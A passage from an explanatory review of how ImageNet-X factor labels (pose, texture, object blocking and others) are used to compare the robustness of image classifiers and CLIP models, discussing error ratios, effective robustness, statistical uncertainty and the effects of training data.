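| Multiple objects, top factor | 41 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Object blocking, top factor | 80 | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| Object blocking, all ticks | 219 | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| Texture, top factor | 283 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Pose, top factor | 15,031 | 1.95 to 2.05 |

Simple intervals like these can include impossible values when a ratio is near its limit. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, all 18 people exposed to a hazard fall ill, as do 7 of 18 who were not exposed. The risk ratio of 2.57 is the highest possible with that baseline, but the usual 95% interval extends to 4.59. Taori and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals for accuracies, which come from the exact binomial distribution and always stay between 0% and 100%.

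Testing more models does not remove this uncertainty, because every model sees the same 80 photographs with object blocking. If these happen to be unusually hard, all of the models will have high ratios. Agreement among a hundred models is therefore much weaker evidence about blocked objects in general than about those 80 photographs. The intervals also do not account for mistakes in the annotators' labels.

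Rankings by ratio tend to have small groups at the top. *New probabilistic interest measures for association rules* (2008) finds that rarer items tend to have higher lift, and that small changes in the minimum group size change the top of the ranking. Error ratios use the same formula as lift, so the choice of cut-off matters for them too. Gustafson and colleagues drop factors with five or fewer photographs, which removes style and brightness. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, keep only ten factors that they judge to have enough photographs. These are the ten largest groups by top factor, so they probably used top factors. Their cut-off removes multiple objects and both kinds of blocking, so their results don't cover these factors.

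### Comparing models of equal accuracy

Instead of the error ratio, Tu and colleagues adapt effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues introduced for comparing a standard test set with a harder one. Taori and colleagues illustrate the need for it with two models. One scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the harder set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly better on the harder set, but its score drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. To judge whether 76% is good, we need to know what models with 90% on the standard set usually score on the harder one.

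For factors, the overall accuracy takes the place of the standard set, and the photographs with one factor take the place of the harder set. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure each model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on the factor.
2. Convert both accuracies to the probit scale.
3. Fit a straight line across the models, which predicts accuracy on the factor from overall accuracy.
4. Convert the prediction for a given model back to a percentage, and subtract it from the model's actual accuracy on the factor.

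The result is the model's factor-level effective robustness. It is positive if the model lies above the line and negative if it lies below.

The probit scale stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean, with that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so going from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as going from 50% to 84%. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explain in *Accuracy on the Line* that a quantity with fixed bounds can follow a straight line only over a limited range. They found that their models fitted straight lines much more closely after the conversion. Across 219 ImageNet models, a line on the probit scale explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, the newly collected test set. Some papers instead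 use the logit scale, the logarithm of the odds, which has much the same effect.

Suppose the fitted line for texture lies 0.7 below the diagonal on the probit scale, where the diagonal marks equal accuracy on texture and overall. The line then predicts about 50% accuracy on texture for a model with 76% overall accuracy, and about 72% for a model with 90%. A model with 90% overall accuracy that scores 76% on texture has an effective robustness of about +4 points. Its error ratio is 2.4, while a model on the line with 76% overall accuracy has a ratio of 2.1. The more accurate model therefore ranks better on effective robustness but worse on error ratio.

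Effective robustness is better for comparing models with very different overall accuracies, such as a zero-shot CLIP model and a supervised one. It compares each model with others of similar overall accuracy, so it does not automatically penalise the more accurate model. The error ratio is better for describing how one model's mistakes are distributed, and it can be calculated without other models.

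Effective robustness is also a poor tool for finding weaknesses that all models share. If every model is equally bad at texture for its accuracy, every model lies on the line and has an effective robustness of 0. The shared weakness shows up only in the line's position below the diagonal. Positive effective robustness also does not guarantee higher accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test with video frames. But the ResNet-50 models with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than those without it.

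The result also depends on which models the line is fitted to. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) fits one line to models trained on ImageNet and another to models trained on YFCC-15M, a different image collection, and a model can be above one line and below the other.

A straight line may be the wrong shape. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) suggests that the good fit on the probit scale may be partly luck, since a line with one bend fits the same ImageNet models equally well. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which most photographs belonged to one group and a few to another. In one dataset, cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Accuracy on the smaller group followed a curve, which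 bent more when the training data contained a stronger misleading cue of the kind that encourages shortcuts. If accuracy on a factor follows such a curve, a straight line will make some models look robust or fragile merely because of their overall accuracy.

For common factors, the fit is good partly because the two accuracies share most of their photographs. Photographs with a tick for pose make up 80% of the set, so accuracy on pose largely determines overall accuracy, and no model can be far from the line. The comparison is more informative for texture, where the overlap is small, but the sampling error is larger. With 283 photographs and 76% accuracy, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 5 points, more than the 4-point advantage in the example. This overstates the uncertainty somewhat, because photographs that are hard for every model also lower the line.

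### Why a non-significant difference does not mean equality

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compare the average error ratios of four groups of models: supervised models trained on ImageNet alone, supervised models trained on more data, self-supervised models, and models trained with methods meant to improve robustness. For each factor, they run an Alexander-Govern test, which checks whether several groups have the same mean without assuming that the groups have equal variances. Their chart fades the bars for factors with a *p*-value above 0.05, where the test found no significant difference.

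A faded bar does not show that the groups are equal on that factor. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a *p*-value is calculated on the assumption that there is no difference, so a high one cannot show that this assumption is true. A high *p*-value can come from having few models in a group or from large differences between models within a group. Self-supervised models with texture ratios scattered between 1.5 and 3 could differ substantially from supervised models on average without the test detecting it.

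To show that two groups are practically equal, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends two one-sided tests, one to rule out differences above the upper bound and one to rule out differences below the lower bound. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. Suppose differences in error ratio of up to 0.25 are negligible. If the interval for the difference between two groups runs from −0.1 to 0.2, we can treat the groups as equivalent for that factor. If it runs from −0.1 to 0.9, the difference is still not significant, but one group's ratio could be much higher than the other's.

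With enough models, the opposite mistake becomes possible, since a test can detect a difference of 0.05 that is too small to matter. In either case, the size of the difference and its interval are more useful than the *p*-value. The number of models can also be misleading, because many of them are closely related. Ten versions of ResNet with slightly different training don't provide ten independent pieces of evidence about convolutional networks, and a test that treats them as independent will give intervals that are too narrow.

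## Surveys of ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-X

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues presented ImageNet-X at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023, together with a survey of existing models. The headline figure is 2,200 models, but the separate analyses cover fewer models or only one kind of network:

| Analysis | Models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy | 209, mostly convolutional networks |
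| Average error ratios of four groups | two supervised groups, a self-supervised group and a group with robustness methods; sizes not stated |
| Close comparisons | a vision transformer (ViT), ResNet-50, SimCLR and DINO |
| Size and depth | three ResNets, three vision transformers and six EfficientNets |
| Strength of augmentation | repeated training runs of ResNet-50 |

The paper has no breakdown of the 2,200 models. Many of them may come from the augmentation runs, because the researchers trained several copies of ResNet-50 at every setting. Copies of one network are poor evidence of whether different networks fail alike, so the evidence for shared failures comes mainly from the 209 models.

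Most of the 209 models come from the collection that Taori and colleagues assembled in 2020. They count 204 models: 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 86 that use some method meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data, such as a billion Instagram photographs. (These three counts add up to 194.) Youbi Idrissi and colleagues added some self-supervised models, only about five if they kept the whole collection. The survey also includes few vision transformers, so it covers the convolutional networks of the 2010s much better than later designs.

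### Accuracy on each factor

For each factor, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues plotted the 209 models' accuracy on photographs where it was the top factor against their overall accuracy. They found that models with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor. They call this consistency surprising, but show it only in plots and report no measure of how closely the points fit a line.

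Most models, including the more accurate ones, fell short on the same five factors: subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape. They did relatively well on pose, pattern, background, colour, partial view, "larger", "brighter" and "darker". The best models seemed to have closed the gap on person blocking and style. The researchers put "smaller" in neither list.

Some of this agreement was inevitable, because pose and background make up so much of the validation set. Overall accuracy also predicts accuracy on texture, which is more informative because texture is the top factor for only 283 photographs.

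The choice of top factor probably also makes pose look easy, because pose is most likely to become the top factor when the annotator found nothing more striking to describe. A photograph of an ordinary dog seen from the side counts towards pose, but if the same dog stands behind a fence, the photograph may count towards object blocking instead. High accuracy on pose may therefore be partly due to these photographs having little else unusual about them.

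The claim about person blocking and style is the least certain, because style is the top factor for only 44 photographs and person blocking for only 60. A model with 85% overall accuracy and a ratio of exactly 1 would make about seven mistakes on the style photographs, and the 95% interval for its ratio would run from about 0.3 to 1.7. For person blocking, the interval would be about 0.4 to 1.6. The gap may have closed, but the groups are too small to rule out a ratio of 1.5.

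### More data, self-supervision and robustness methods

The researchers averaged error ratios within each of the four groups of models and found them comparable, with a few differences that they call minor. Self-supervised models seemed slightly more robust on seven factors: colour, larger, darker, style, object blocking, subcategory and texture. Supervised models trained on more data did better on person blocking.

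The self-supervised models' advantage may come from the ratio itself, which tends to be lower for less accurate models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a newer comparison of image classifiers, reports an average accuracy of 75% for self-supervised models with a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, and 81% for the supervised models it compares them with. If texture triples the odds of a mistake for both groups, their ratios will be 2.0 and 2.2, and the self-supervised models will look slightly more robust even though they are not. This effect is less likely to explain why models trained on more data do better on person blocking, because those models are usually more accurate, which should raise their ratios, but that result still depends on 60 photographs.

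"Self-supervised" is also a broad label. *Beyond Accuracy* scores models on object focus, or how much they rely on the object rather than its background. Self-supervised models with frozen networks score 0.88, below the 0.93 of their supervised counterparts. When researchers retrain the whole network on ImageNet, self-supervised models score 0.95 and their accuracy rises to 84%, so they beat the supervised models on both measures. An average over all self-supervised models could hide this difference.

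More training data raised accuracy on every factor in the ImageNet-X survey, while robustness methods brought no significant improvement. These methods included CutMix, which pastes part of one training photograph into another, and AutoAugment, which searches for useful combinations of alterations. The models trained on more data still had error ratios close to those of the other groups, so their mistakes were similarly distributed.

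Taori and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion with other test sets. In their experiments, only more varied training data improved robustness on several collections of unaltered photographs, and even that did not always work. Some models trained on 100 times as much data as ImageNet gained no robustness. The two papers share most of their models, so their results do not independently confirm each other.

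### Four models side by side

The survey's closest comparisons involve a supervised ViT, a supervised ResNet-50, and two self-supervised models, SimCLR (a ResNet) and DINO (a ViT).

The ViT has 84% overall accuracy. Its error ratios are highest for texture, object blocking and subcategory, at 2.02 to 2.11, so it misclassifies about a third of the photographs with each factor. Their order means little, since 80 photographs are too few to separate object blocking from the other two.

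ResNet-50 shares most of these weaknesses. Like the ViT, it makes extra mistakes on texture, both kinds of blocking, subcategory, darker pictures and multiple objects. The results for darker pictures and person blocking don't match the plots of the 209 models well. In those plots, darker was among the easy factors, and the best models no longer had trouble with person blocking. Yet person blocking is the fourth-worst factor for the ViT, which is a fairly accurate model.

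On texture, the prevalence shift is +1.48 for ResNet-50 and +1.1 for the ViT. Since ResNet-50's overall accuracy is about 76%, it gets about 60% of the 283 texture photographs wrong (about 168), while the ViT gets about 34% wrong (about 95). The difference in error rate is large, but the difference in prevalence shift, 0.38, is close to the smallest that 283 photographs can establish. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of error of about 0.42 either way. The real margin should be somewhat narrower, because both networks were tested on the same photographs.

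The difference may not come from architecture, because the ViT had also seen more photographs, having trained on the full ImageNet-21k collection. Vishniakov and colleagues made a fairer comparison between two supervised models of equal accuracy, a ViT and a ConvNeXt, which is a modern convolutional network. The two differed noticeably only on style and person blocking.

The largest contrast that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues highlight is on multiple objects, where supervised ResNet-50 has a shift of +1.03 and SimCLR has +0.22. Only 41 photographs have multiple objects as their top factor. ResNet-50's shift corresponds to 20 mistakes on them, and SimCLR's to 15 if its overall accuracy is about 70%. The intervals for the two ratios overlap, at about 1.4 to 2.7 for ResNet-50 and 0.7 to 1.7 for SimCLR. Self-supervision could still make a difference here, but the evidence for it is a gap of five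 mistakes. The researchers suspect that SimCLR's heavier use of colour changes in training explains the differences between these two models.

The ViT and DINO have remarkably similar profiles, according to the researchers, even though one learned from labels and the other did not. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021), offer a possible reason why training methods and architectures matter so little. They shifted, zoomed, rotated and recoloured photographs by computer, and measured how much a network's internal description changed:

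invariance = (*b* − *d*) / *b*

Here *d* is the distance between the descriptions of the original and altered photographs, and *b* is the distance between the descriptions of two random photographs. A value of 1 means that the alteration made no difference. After training, a ResNet-18 and a large ViT had similar invariance to shifting and zooming. Training made networks less sensitive to shifts and colour changes but more sensitive to rotation. The researchers conclude that invariance comes mainly from the training photographs.

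If so, models trained on the same photographs should learn to ignore much the same differences and have trouble with the same others. This fits the ImageNet-X results but does not directly test them, because a network's description of a photograph can change a great deal without changing the predicted class, and software cannot produce most of the sixteen factors.

Model size has mixed effects. Deeper ResNets had lower ratios on most factors but considerably higher ones on object blocking. In EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks of increasing size, ratios rose with size. We would expect ratios to rise if larger models are more accurate and nothing else changes. The falling ratios of the deeper ResNets are therefore more likely to reflect real progress, although three networks are a small sample.

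### Profiles within groups of classes

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also sorted the 1,000 classes into 17 groups. The ViT was least accurate on vessels (67%), snakes (72%) and commodities (73%), a group that includes clothing and home appliances. Its accuracy on dogs was 76%. These are the factors with the highest error ratios in each group:

| Class group | ViT | DINO | ResNet-50 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
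| Dogs | multiple objects 3.9, person blocking 3.9, subcategory 3.4 | multiple objects 4.5, person blocking 4.5, subcategory 3.1 | multiple objects 4.6, person blocking 4.6, subcategory 4.2 | person blocking 2.9, subcategory 2.7, darker 2.4 |
| Snakes | object blocking 3.4, person blocking 3.4, darker 3.4 | object blocking 3.3, person blocking 3.3, partial view 2.9 | object blocking 3.2, person blocking 3.2, shape and texture 2.1 | object blocking 2.5, person blocking 2.5, partial view 2.2 |
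| Vessels | object blocking 2.9, texture 1.8, larger 1.7 | object blocking 2.6, texture 1.8, style 1.7 | object blocking 2.4, brighter 2.4, larger 1.9 | object blocking 1.9, texture 1.5, partial view 1.4 |
| Commodities | style 3.5, darker 2.1, larger and texture 1.8 | style 3.3, object blocking 2.3, darker 2.0 | style 3.1, brighter 3.1, larger 2.6 | style 2.5, brighter 2.5, texture 1.7 |

At first sight, the four models have similar problems within each group, but the problems differ a lot between groups. Blocking is the main problem for snakes and vessels, while style is the main problem for commodities. For dogs, the main problems are other objects, people and subcategory.

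Many of these ratios must come from very few photographs, however, because several values in a column are identical. ResNet-50, for example, has a ratio of 4.6 for two factors among dogs. Values also repeat in other class groups. Among primates, ResNet-50 has a ratio of exactly 4.4 for style, subcategory, shape and texture. It probably misclassified every photograph in all four sets, which would give each the highest ratio possible for primates. That could easily happen with one or two photographs per set, but is unlikely with fifty.

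For insects, the ViT has a ratio of 7.1 for both style and darker, so it probably missed every photograph in both sets. DINO has 6.6 for darker and exactly half that, 3.3, for style, so it may have missed one style photograph out of two. The researchers nevertheless give insects as an example of the ViT's susceptibility to style.

Ratios also differ widely between models. For snakes in darker pictures, the ViT has a ratio of 3.4 and the other three models have 0. For birds with a person in the way, ResNet-50 has 11.9 and the others have 0. These groups are small enough that one photograph could account for such differences. One photograph could also explain the agreement on blocked snakes, since four models can easily fail on the same hard image.

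The common factors are more reliable. Pose has a ratio of 0.8 for dogs in all four models and between 0.4 and 0.6 for food, so the ratio varies less between models than between class groups. A single overall profile therefore hides real differences between kinds of object, although the table above doesn't show exactly what most of them are.

The high ratios for subcategory among dogs also need caution, because ImageNet's dog classes are already breeds and it is unclear what a distinct type or breed within one would be. Some of these photographs may be mislabeled and show a dog of another breed.

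### How similar the profiles are

The best evidence for a shared profile comes from repeating the analysis with every factor ticked for a photograph, instead of only its top factor. The six factors with the highest ratios in the chart of the four groups (shape, multiple objects, person blocking, object blocking, subcategory and texture) again ranked highest, in a slightly different order. Most of these factors have many more photographs when every tick counts, which makes their ratios more precise. For a model with 84% accuracy and a ratio of 2, the margin of error is about 0.13 for multiple objects (1,837 photographs) and 0.19 for texture (878).

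The order of the other factors is less stable. Style was the tenth easiest factor when only top factors were counted and the fourth easiest when all ticks were, while brighter moved from third to tenth. Both groups are small when only top factors count, and brighter has only 95 photographs even with all ticks. The survey therefore supports a rough division between harder and easier factors, but not a full ranking. It also does not explain why the six are harder. Part of the pattern could come from the recorded labels, which are less accurate on the factors where models do badly.

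Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also correlated models' error ratios on each factor with their performance on other test sets. For greyscale pictures, the strongest correlation was with colour (0.79), as one would hope. But for ObjectNet, whose makers varied background, rotation and viewpoint, the three strongest correlations were with texture (0.98), subcategory (0.97) and shape (0.96), rather than pose or background. Correlations this high with factors that ObjectNet was not designed to vary may largely reflect differences in general accuracy, so they may not show what causes models to fail on it.

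A later survey, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024), tested 962 models, including far more transformers, and sorted their mistakes differently. Its software first discards mistakes where the model named something that is in the picture. It then looks for an explanation of each remaining mistake, such as confusion with a very similar class or with an object that often appears alongside the right one. Mistakes without an explanation count as severe failures.

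They found that a model's accuracy predicts the share of almost every type of mistake, and that knowing its architecture adds little to the prediction. Among the most accurate models trained on at least 50 million images, the 28 convolutional networks differed only slightly from the 79 transformers. This supports the ImageNet-X result where its own sample was weakest. Only mistakes on unusual examples of a class had no strong relation to accuracy. But the list of unusual examples came from an expert review of mistakes by two leading models, and for one of those models it contained only 30 photographs.

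Peychev and colleagues also found that the mix of mistakes changes as models improve, though models of equal accuracy can still fail alike. The share of severe failures falls as accuracy rises, and for human-made objects it falls about three times as fast once accuracy passes 93% (counting any object in the picture as a correct answer). The mix varies more between kinds of object than between architectures. Confusion between similar classes explains up to 88% of the remaining mistakes on animals and other organisms, but at most 50% on human-made objects.

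## Image-text models and larger pretraining sets

Most of the 209 models in the ImageNet-X survey date from before CLIP, which appeared in 2021. CLIP learns from captions instead of ImageNet's labels, and from far more photographs, so it is a good test of whether different training leads to different failures. Two research groups have scored CLIP models factor by factor, and both found that several of the hard factors are less hard for CLIP than for ImageNet-trained models, but still hard.

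### Four matched models

Vishniakov and colleagues compared a ConvNeXt (89 million parameters) and a ViT (87 million), each in a supervised and a CLIP version. The supervised versions trained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The CLIP versions trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web, and had no ImageNet training. The two architectures have almost the same accuracy under each type of training, but the CLIP versions score about 18 points lower than the supervised ones.

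Architecture made little difference for CLIP either. The supervised pair had differed only on style and person blocking, and the CLIP pair differed on style, multiple objects and darker pictures. When only top factors count, each of these four factors has just 41 to 123 photographs, so the differences may be due to chance.

Six factors had high error ratios for all four models: *smaller*, *object blocking*, *person blocking*, *shape*, *subcategory* and *texture*. *Texture* had the highest ratio in every model. The six hardest factors in the earlier survey were the same, except that they included *multiple objects* instead of *smaller*. The hard factors therefore stayed mostly the same with better architectures and a very different way of training.

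CLIP's ratios were lower than those of the supervised models, especially for the factors shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker. The researchers think this is likely because CLIP's training data is more diverse.

### Correcting for CLIP's lower accuracy

Error ratios tend to be lower for less accurate models, so CLIP would have some advantage here even if it handled every factor exactly as the supervised models do. The paper's appendix makes it possible to estimate how much. It adds models of other sizes and gives each one a single ImageNet-X score, apparently its mean error ratio over the factors:

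| Models | ConvNeXt accuracy | ConvNeXt score | ViT accuracy | ViT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base | 66.3% | 1.23 | 67.0% | 1.19 |
| CLIP, large | 75.2% | 1.26 | 74.8% | 1.33 |
| CLIP, huge | 78.6% | 1.32 | 77.3% | 1.31 |
| Supervised, smallest | 82.9% | 1.48 | 83.1% | 1.46 |
| Supervised, base | 85.5% | 1.43 | 85.5% | 1.45 |
| Supervised, huge | 87.0% | 1.50 | 87.2% | 1.50 |

If an average factor multiplies the odds of a mistake by the same amount for CLIP as for supervised models, the base-size supervised models' average score of 1.44 would fall to 1.31 at CLIP's accuracy. Some factors are much harder than others, and allowing for this lowers the prediction to about 1.27. The base-size CLIP models actually average 1.21. On these assumptions, the accuracy gap accounts for between just over half and three quarters of the difference in scores.

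The huge CLIP models are a better test because they are closer in accuracy to the smallest supervised models. The huge CLIP ConvNeXt scores 1.32 at 78.6% accuracy, and the smallest supervised ConvNeXt scores 1.48 at 82.9%. The same calculation predicts about 1.44 for the CLIP model, so accuracy explains only about 0.04 of the 0.16 gap. The CLIP model is also twelve times as large, but size hardly affects the scores of the supervised models.

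That leaves a difference of about 0.12, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A mean over factors gives "brighter", which covers very few photographs, as much weight as pose. If only top factors count, the margin of error for one supervised model's score is also about 0.12. Counting all ticks would roughly halve that margin, and some of the error cancels when two models are tested on the same photographs. In the appendix, all six CLIP models score lower than all nine supervised models, but they share a test set, so the result could still come from an unrepresentative set of photographs.

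### Ten factors across 255 models

Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, dealt with the accuracy gap by using factor-level effective robustness, which compares a model's accuracy on a factor with what its overall accuracy predicts. They tested 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models with further training on ImageNet, and 127 ImageNet models that had not learned from captions. In an extended study, Tu and colleagues increased the two CLIP groups to 84 and 44 models, and their main findings for the ten factors stayed the same. A dash marks a comparison that they do not describe:

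| Factor | Zero-shot CLIP compared with ImageNet models | CLIP training data with better results | CLIP after further ImageNet training, compared with zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | better | – | – |
| Smaller | better | – | – |
| Colour | better | – | – |
| Shape | better | LAION | – |
| Texture | better | – | worse |
| Larger | better | mixed | worse |
| Background | similar | WIT | – |
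| Pattern | – | – | better |
| Partial view | worse | – | better |
| Pose | worse | WIT | – |

The results agree with those of Vishniakov and colleagues on shape, subcategory and texture. The ten factors did not include object blocking or darker, so the evidence for CLIP's advantage on those two comes only from the comparison of four models.

Tu and colleagues plot these results but don't state how many percentage points CLIP gains or loses. The size matters, particularly for pose, because a model that beats another of equal overall accuracy on some photographs has to do worse on others. Counting each photograph under its top factor, the six factors on which CLIP does better cover 9,282 photographs, and pose covers 15,031. If CLIP had an average advantage of 3 points on the six and made up for it entirely on pose, it would lose about 1.9 points there. Its weakness on pose could therefore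 be largely a result of doing better on other factors at the same overall accuracy, rather than a particular difficulty with rotated objects.

Dogs may also contribute to CLIP's apparent weakness on pose, since photographs of dogs are more likely to be marked for pose. If zero-shot CLIP has trouble telling breeds apart, it will look weak on pose whatever the dogs' pose. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives this some support. It examined a CLIP ViT's mistakes on original and altered photographs and found that confusion between similar classes was the largest source of error throughout. But that result is not specific to dogs, and neither of the factor studies compares models within classes.

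### Mistakes that come from class names

Zero-shot CLIP matches a photograph to a written class name. If the name is ambiguous or its meaning differs slightly from that of ImageNet's label, CLIP can make mistakes that a supervised model cannot. These mistakes occur on ordinary and unusual photographs of a class alike, so they bring all of the error ratios closer to 1, even if the image network is no better at handling unusual pictures.

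For example, take a supervised model that gets 14.5% of all photographs and 29% of texture photographs wrong, a ratio of 2. Suppose that class names now cause it to miss another fifth of the photographs, regardless of texture:

overall error rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.145 = 31.6%

error rate on texture = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.29 = 43.2%

The ratio drops to 1.4, although the model's vision has not changed. Its overall accuracy is now 68%, close to that of the base-size CLIP models. Adjusting for accuracy does not solve the problem. Texture now multiplies the odds of a mistake by 1.6 instead of 2.4, so the model would also appear more robust in the comparison by Tu and colleagues.

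This could explain a good part of their table. If CLIP's ratios are closer to 1 than those of other models, CLIP should look better on hard factors and worse on easy ones. It does look better on subcategory, smaller, shape and texture, which are hard, and worse on pose and partial view, which are easy. The colour and larger factors don't fit this pattern, because CLIP does better on them even though the earlier survey found them easy.

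Tu and colleagues tested five CLIP models with several sets of captions, including some written by language models. For the two models whose results they list, average accuracy varied by no more than three points. The models also stayed on the same trend line for pattern, the factor they give as an example. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because better captions may remove only a few of the naming mistakes, and pattern is not one of the factors on which CLIP has an advantage. A more direct test would be to freeze CLIP's image network, train a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels, and see whether the advantage on texture remains.

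### Further training on ImageNet

Fine-tuning CLIP, which means training it further on the target task of recognizing ImageNet's 1,000 classes, made it more accurate overall. Relative to their overall accuracy, the fine-tuned models did better than zero-shot CLIP on the pattern and partial view factors but worse on texture and larger. They also did better on subcategory, shape and pattern than models pretrained on large datasets without captions, so fine-tuning seems to preserve some benefit of CLIP's original training.

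Tu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning teaches CLIP misleading cues that happen to work on ImageNet. The loss on texture fits this idea, as do their separate tests of whether models rely on shape or texture. But fine-tuning also teaches a model what ImageNet means by each class, so it should remove naming mistakes. Removing them would by itself make CLIP look worse on a hard factor such as texture and better on easy ones such as partial view and pattern. The factor "larger" is again the exception.

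Different ways of fine-tuning had different effects on four CLIP models:

- CoOp and PromptSRC, which learn better prompts for the model instead of retraining it, left the zero-shot profile largely intact.
- FLYP, which continues CLIP's own method of matching images and text, improved results on pattern but reduced them on larger. Tip-Adapter, a method that needs little training, did the same.
- LP-FT, which trains a classifier on frozen features before retraining the whole network, preserved robustness on several factors.
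- WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, slightly weakened results on larger.

The LP-FT result is the most informative because these models do learn ImageNet's labels. If naming mistakes fully explained the zero-shot profile, fine-tuning should have changed it more. However, much of the reported harm from fine-tuning concerns the factor "larger", which is a top factor for only 151 photographs.

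Two other findings suggest that a final round of ImageNet training affects what a model gets wrong. Vishniakov and colleagues found in preliminary tests that self-supervised models behaved like supervised ones, so they left them out. The similarity may have arisen because both kinds of model were trained last on ImageNet's labels. In a master's thesis that used rendered scenes, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning often made models rely more on the background.

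### The source and size of the training data

Most of the zero-shot CLIP models in this comparison were trained on either WIT, OpenAI's private training set for the original CLIP, or LAION, the public alternative. The two groups follow different trends for each factor. At the same accuracy, LAION models do better on shape, while WIT models do better on background and pose.

Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION all follow the same trend. More data from the same source made models more accurate but did not change which factors were unusually hard for models of their accuracy. We would expect this if the mixture of photographs determines which factors are hard, since a larger sample from the same source has much the same mixture.

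The comparison between sources is less conclusive because OpenAI trained the WIT models and other groups trained the LAION models, so the models may also differ in how they were trained. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would have to train the same network in the same way on both collections.

Tu and colleagues come closer to this by comparing networks of the same design trained on filtered and unfiltered data. MetaCLIP selects and balances web data using a list of concepts, and DFN uses a trained network to choose good image-text pairs. They report accuracy on three factors, along with an average over seven test sets, including ImageNet:

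| Image network | Training data | Larger | Shape | Colour | Average over seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 67% | 56% | 63% | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP, 400 million | 75% | 61% | 67% | 67% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 69% | 60% | 67% | 64% |
| ViT-B/16 | DFN, 2 billion | 80% | 66% | 73% | 70% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 75% | 64% | 70% | 68% |
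| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP, 400 million | 74% | 67% | 74% | 76% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82% | 66% | 72% | 72% |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN, 2 billion | 85% | 74% | 79% | 78% |

Across all seven pairs in the study, including three not shown here, filtering raised accuracy in 18 of 21 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one. DFN improved accuracy on shape by 6 points for the smaller network and 8 for the larger one, which is more than sampling error is likely to produce. Most of the smaller differences could be chance.

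These gains don't show that filtering changed the profile, because the filtered models are more accurate in general. The overall ImageNet accuracies reported by Vishniakov and colleagues can be used to calculate error ratios for two of the LAION models. ViT-B/16, trained on 400 million pairs, has 67.0% overall accuracy and error ratios of 1.33 for shape and 1.12 for colour. ViT-L/14, trained on 2 billion pairs, has 74.8% overall accuracy and ratios of 1.35 and 1.11. With the larger network and five times as much data, accuracy on unusually shaped objects rose by 10 points, but the error ratio for shape hardly changed.

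### Could rare training examples explain the shared weaknesses?

In the extended study, all the models were less accurate on photographs annotated with the factors smaller, shape or texture than they were overall. Tu and colleagues suggest that such variations are rare in training data, so models learn to rely on typical shapes, textures and sizes. They argue that models cope better with background and partial view because training data contains plenty of examples. They conclude that training data and objectives, rather than architecture, influence the shared weaknesses.

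This can be consistent with their finding that different data sources lead to different profiles. Changing from WIT to LAION moves a model up or down relative to other models, but every model stays below the diagonal on the hard factors. Two collections of web photographs could both contain very few shorn sheep, for example, even if they differ in many other ways.

The harder problem is that nobody seems to have counted the shorn sheep in either collection. The labels for 12,000 ImageNet training photographs allow a rough check of whether rarity explains the failures of models trained on ImageNet, and the results are mixed. Texture is rare, as annotators ticked it on only about 2% of the photographs. But they ticked "smaller" on 9.9% and "partial view" on no more than 4%, so rarity would predict that models find partial views harder than small objects, and the reverse is true. Cropping during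 training could account for some of this, because it creates many additional partial views. Small objects may also be hard because they occupy few pixels.

Tu and colleagues propose a way to estimate how often each factor occurs in a training set. A network such as ResNet-50 would produce a numerical description of each labelled ImageNet-X photograph, and researchers would average the descriptions for each factor. They would then assign every training photograph to the factor with the closest average and count the photographs for each factor. However, the "texture" label means that an object's texture is unusual for its class. An average over sheep, furniture and snakes with unusual textures may mostly reflect which objects are in the pictures, so the counts would need checking against human labels.

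### Newer encoders and multimodal language models

The newest models with ImageNet-X results in these studies are SigLIP, MetaCLIP, DFN and ViTamin, all from 2023 or 2024. Tu and colleagues found that changing the training method, as SigLIP and ViTamin do, can move a model away from the trend of the original CLIP models. No factor-by-factor ImageNet-X results seem to exist for DINOv3, SigLIP 2 or recent multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

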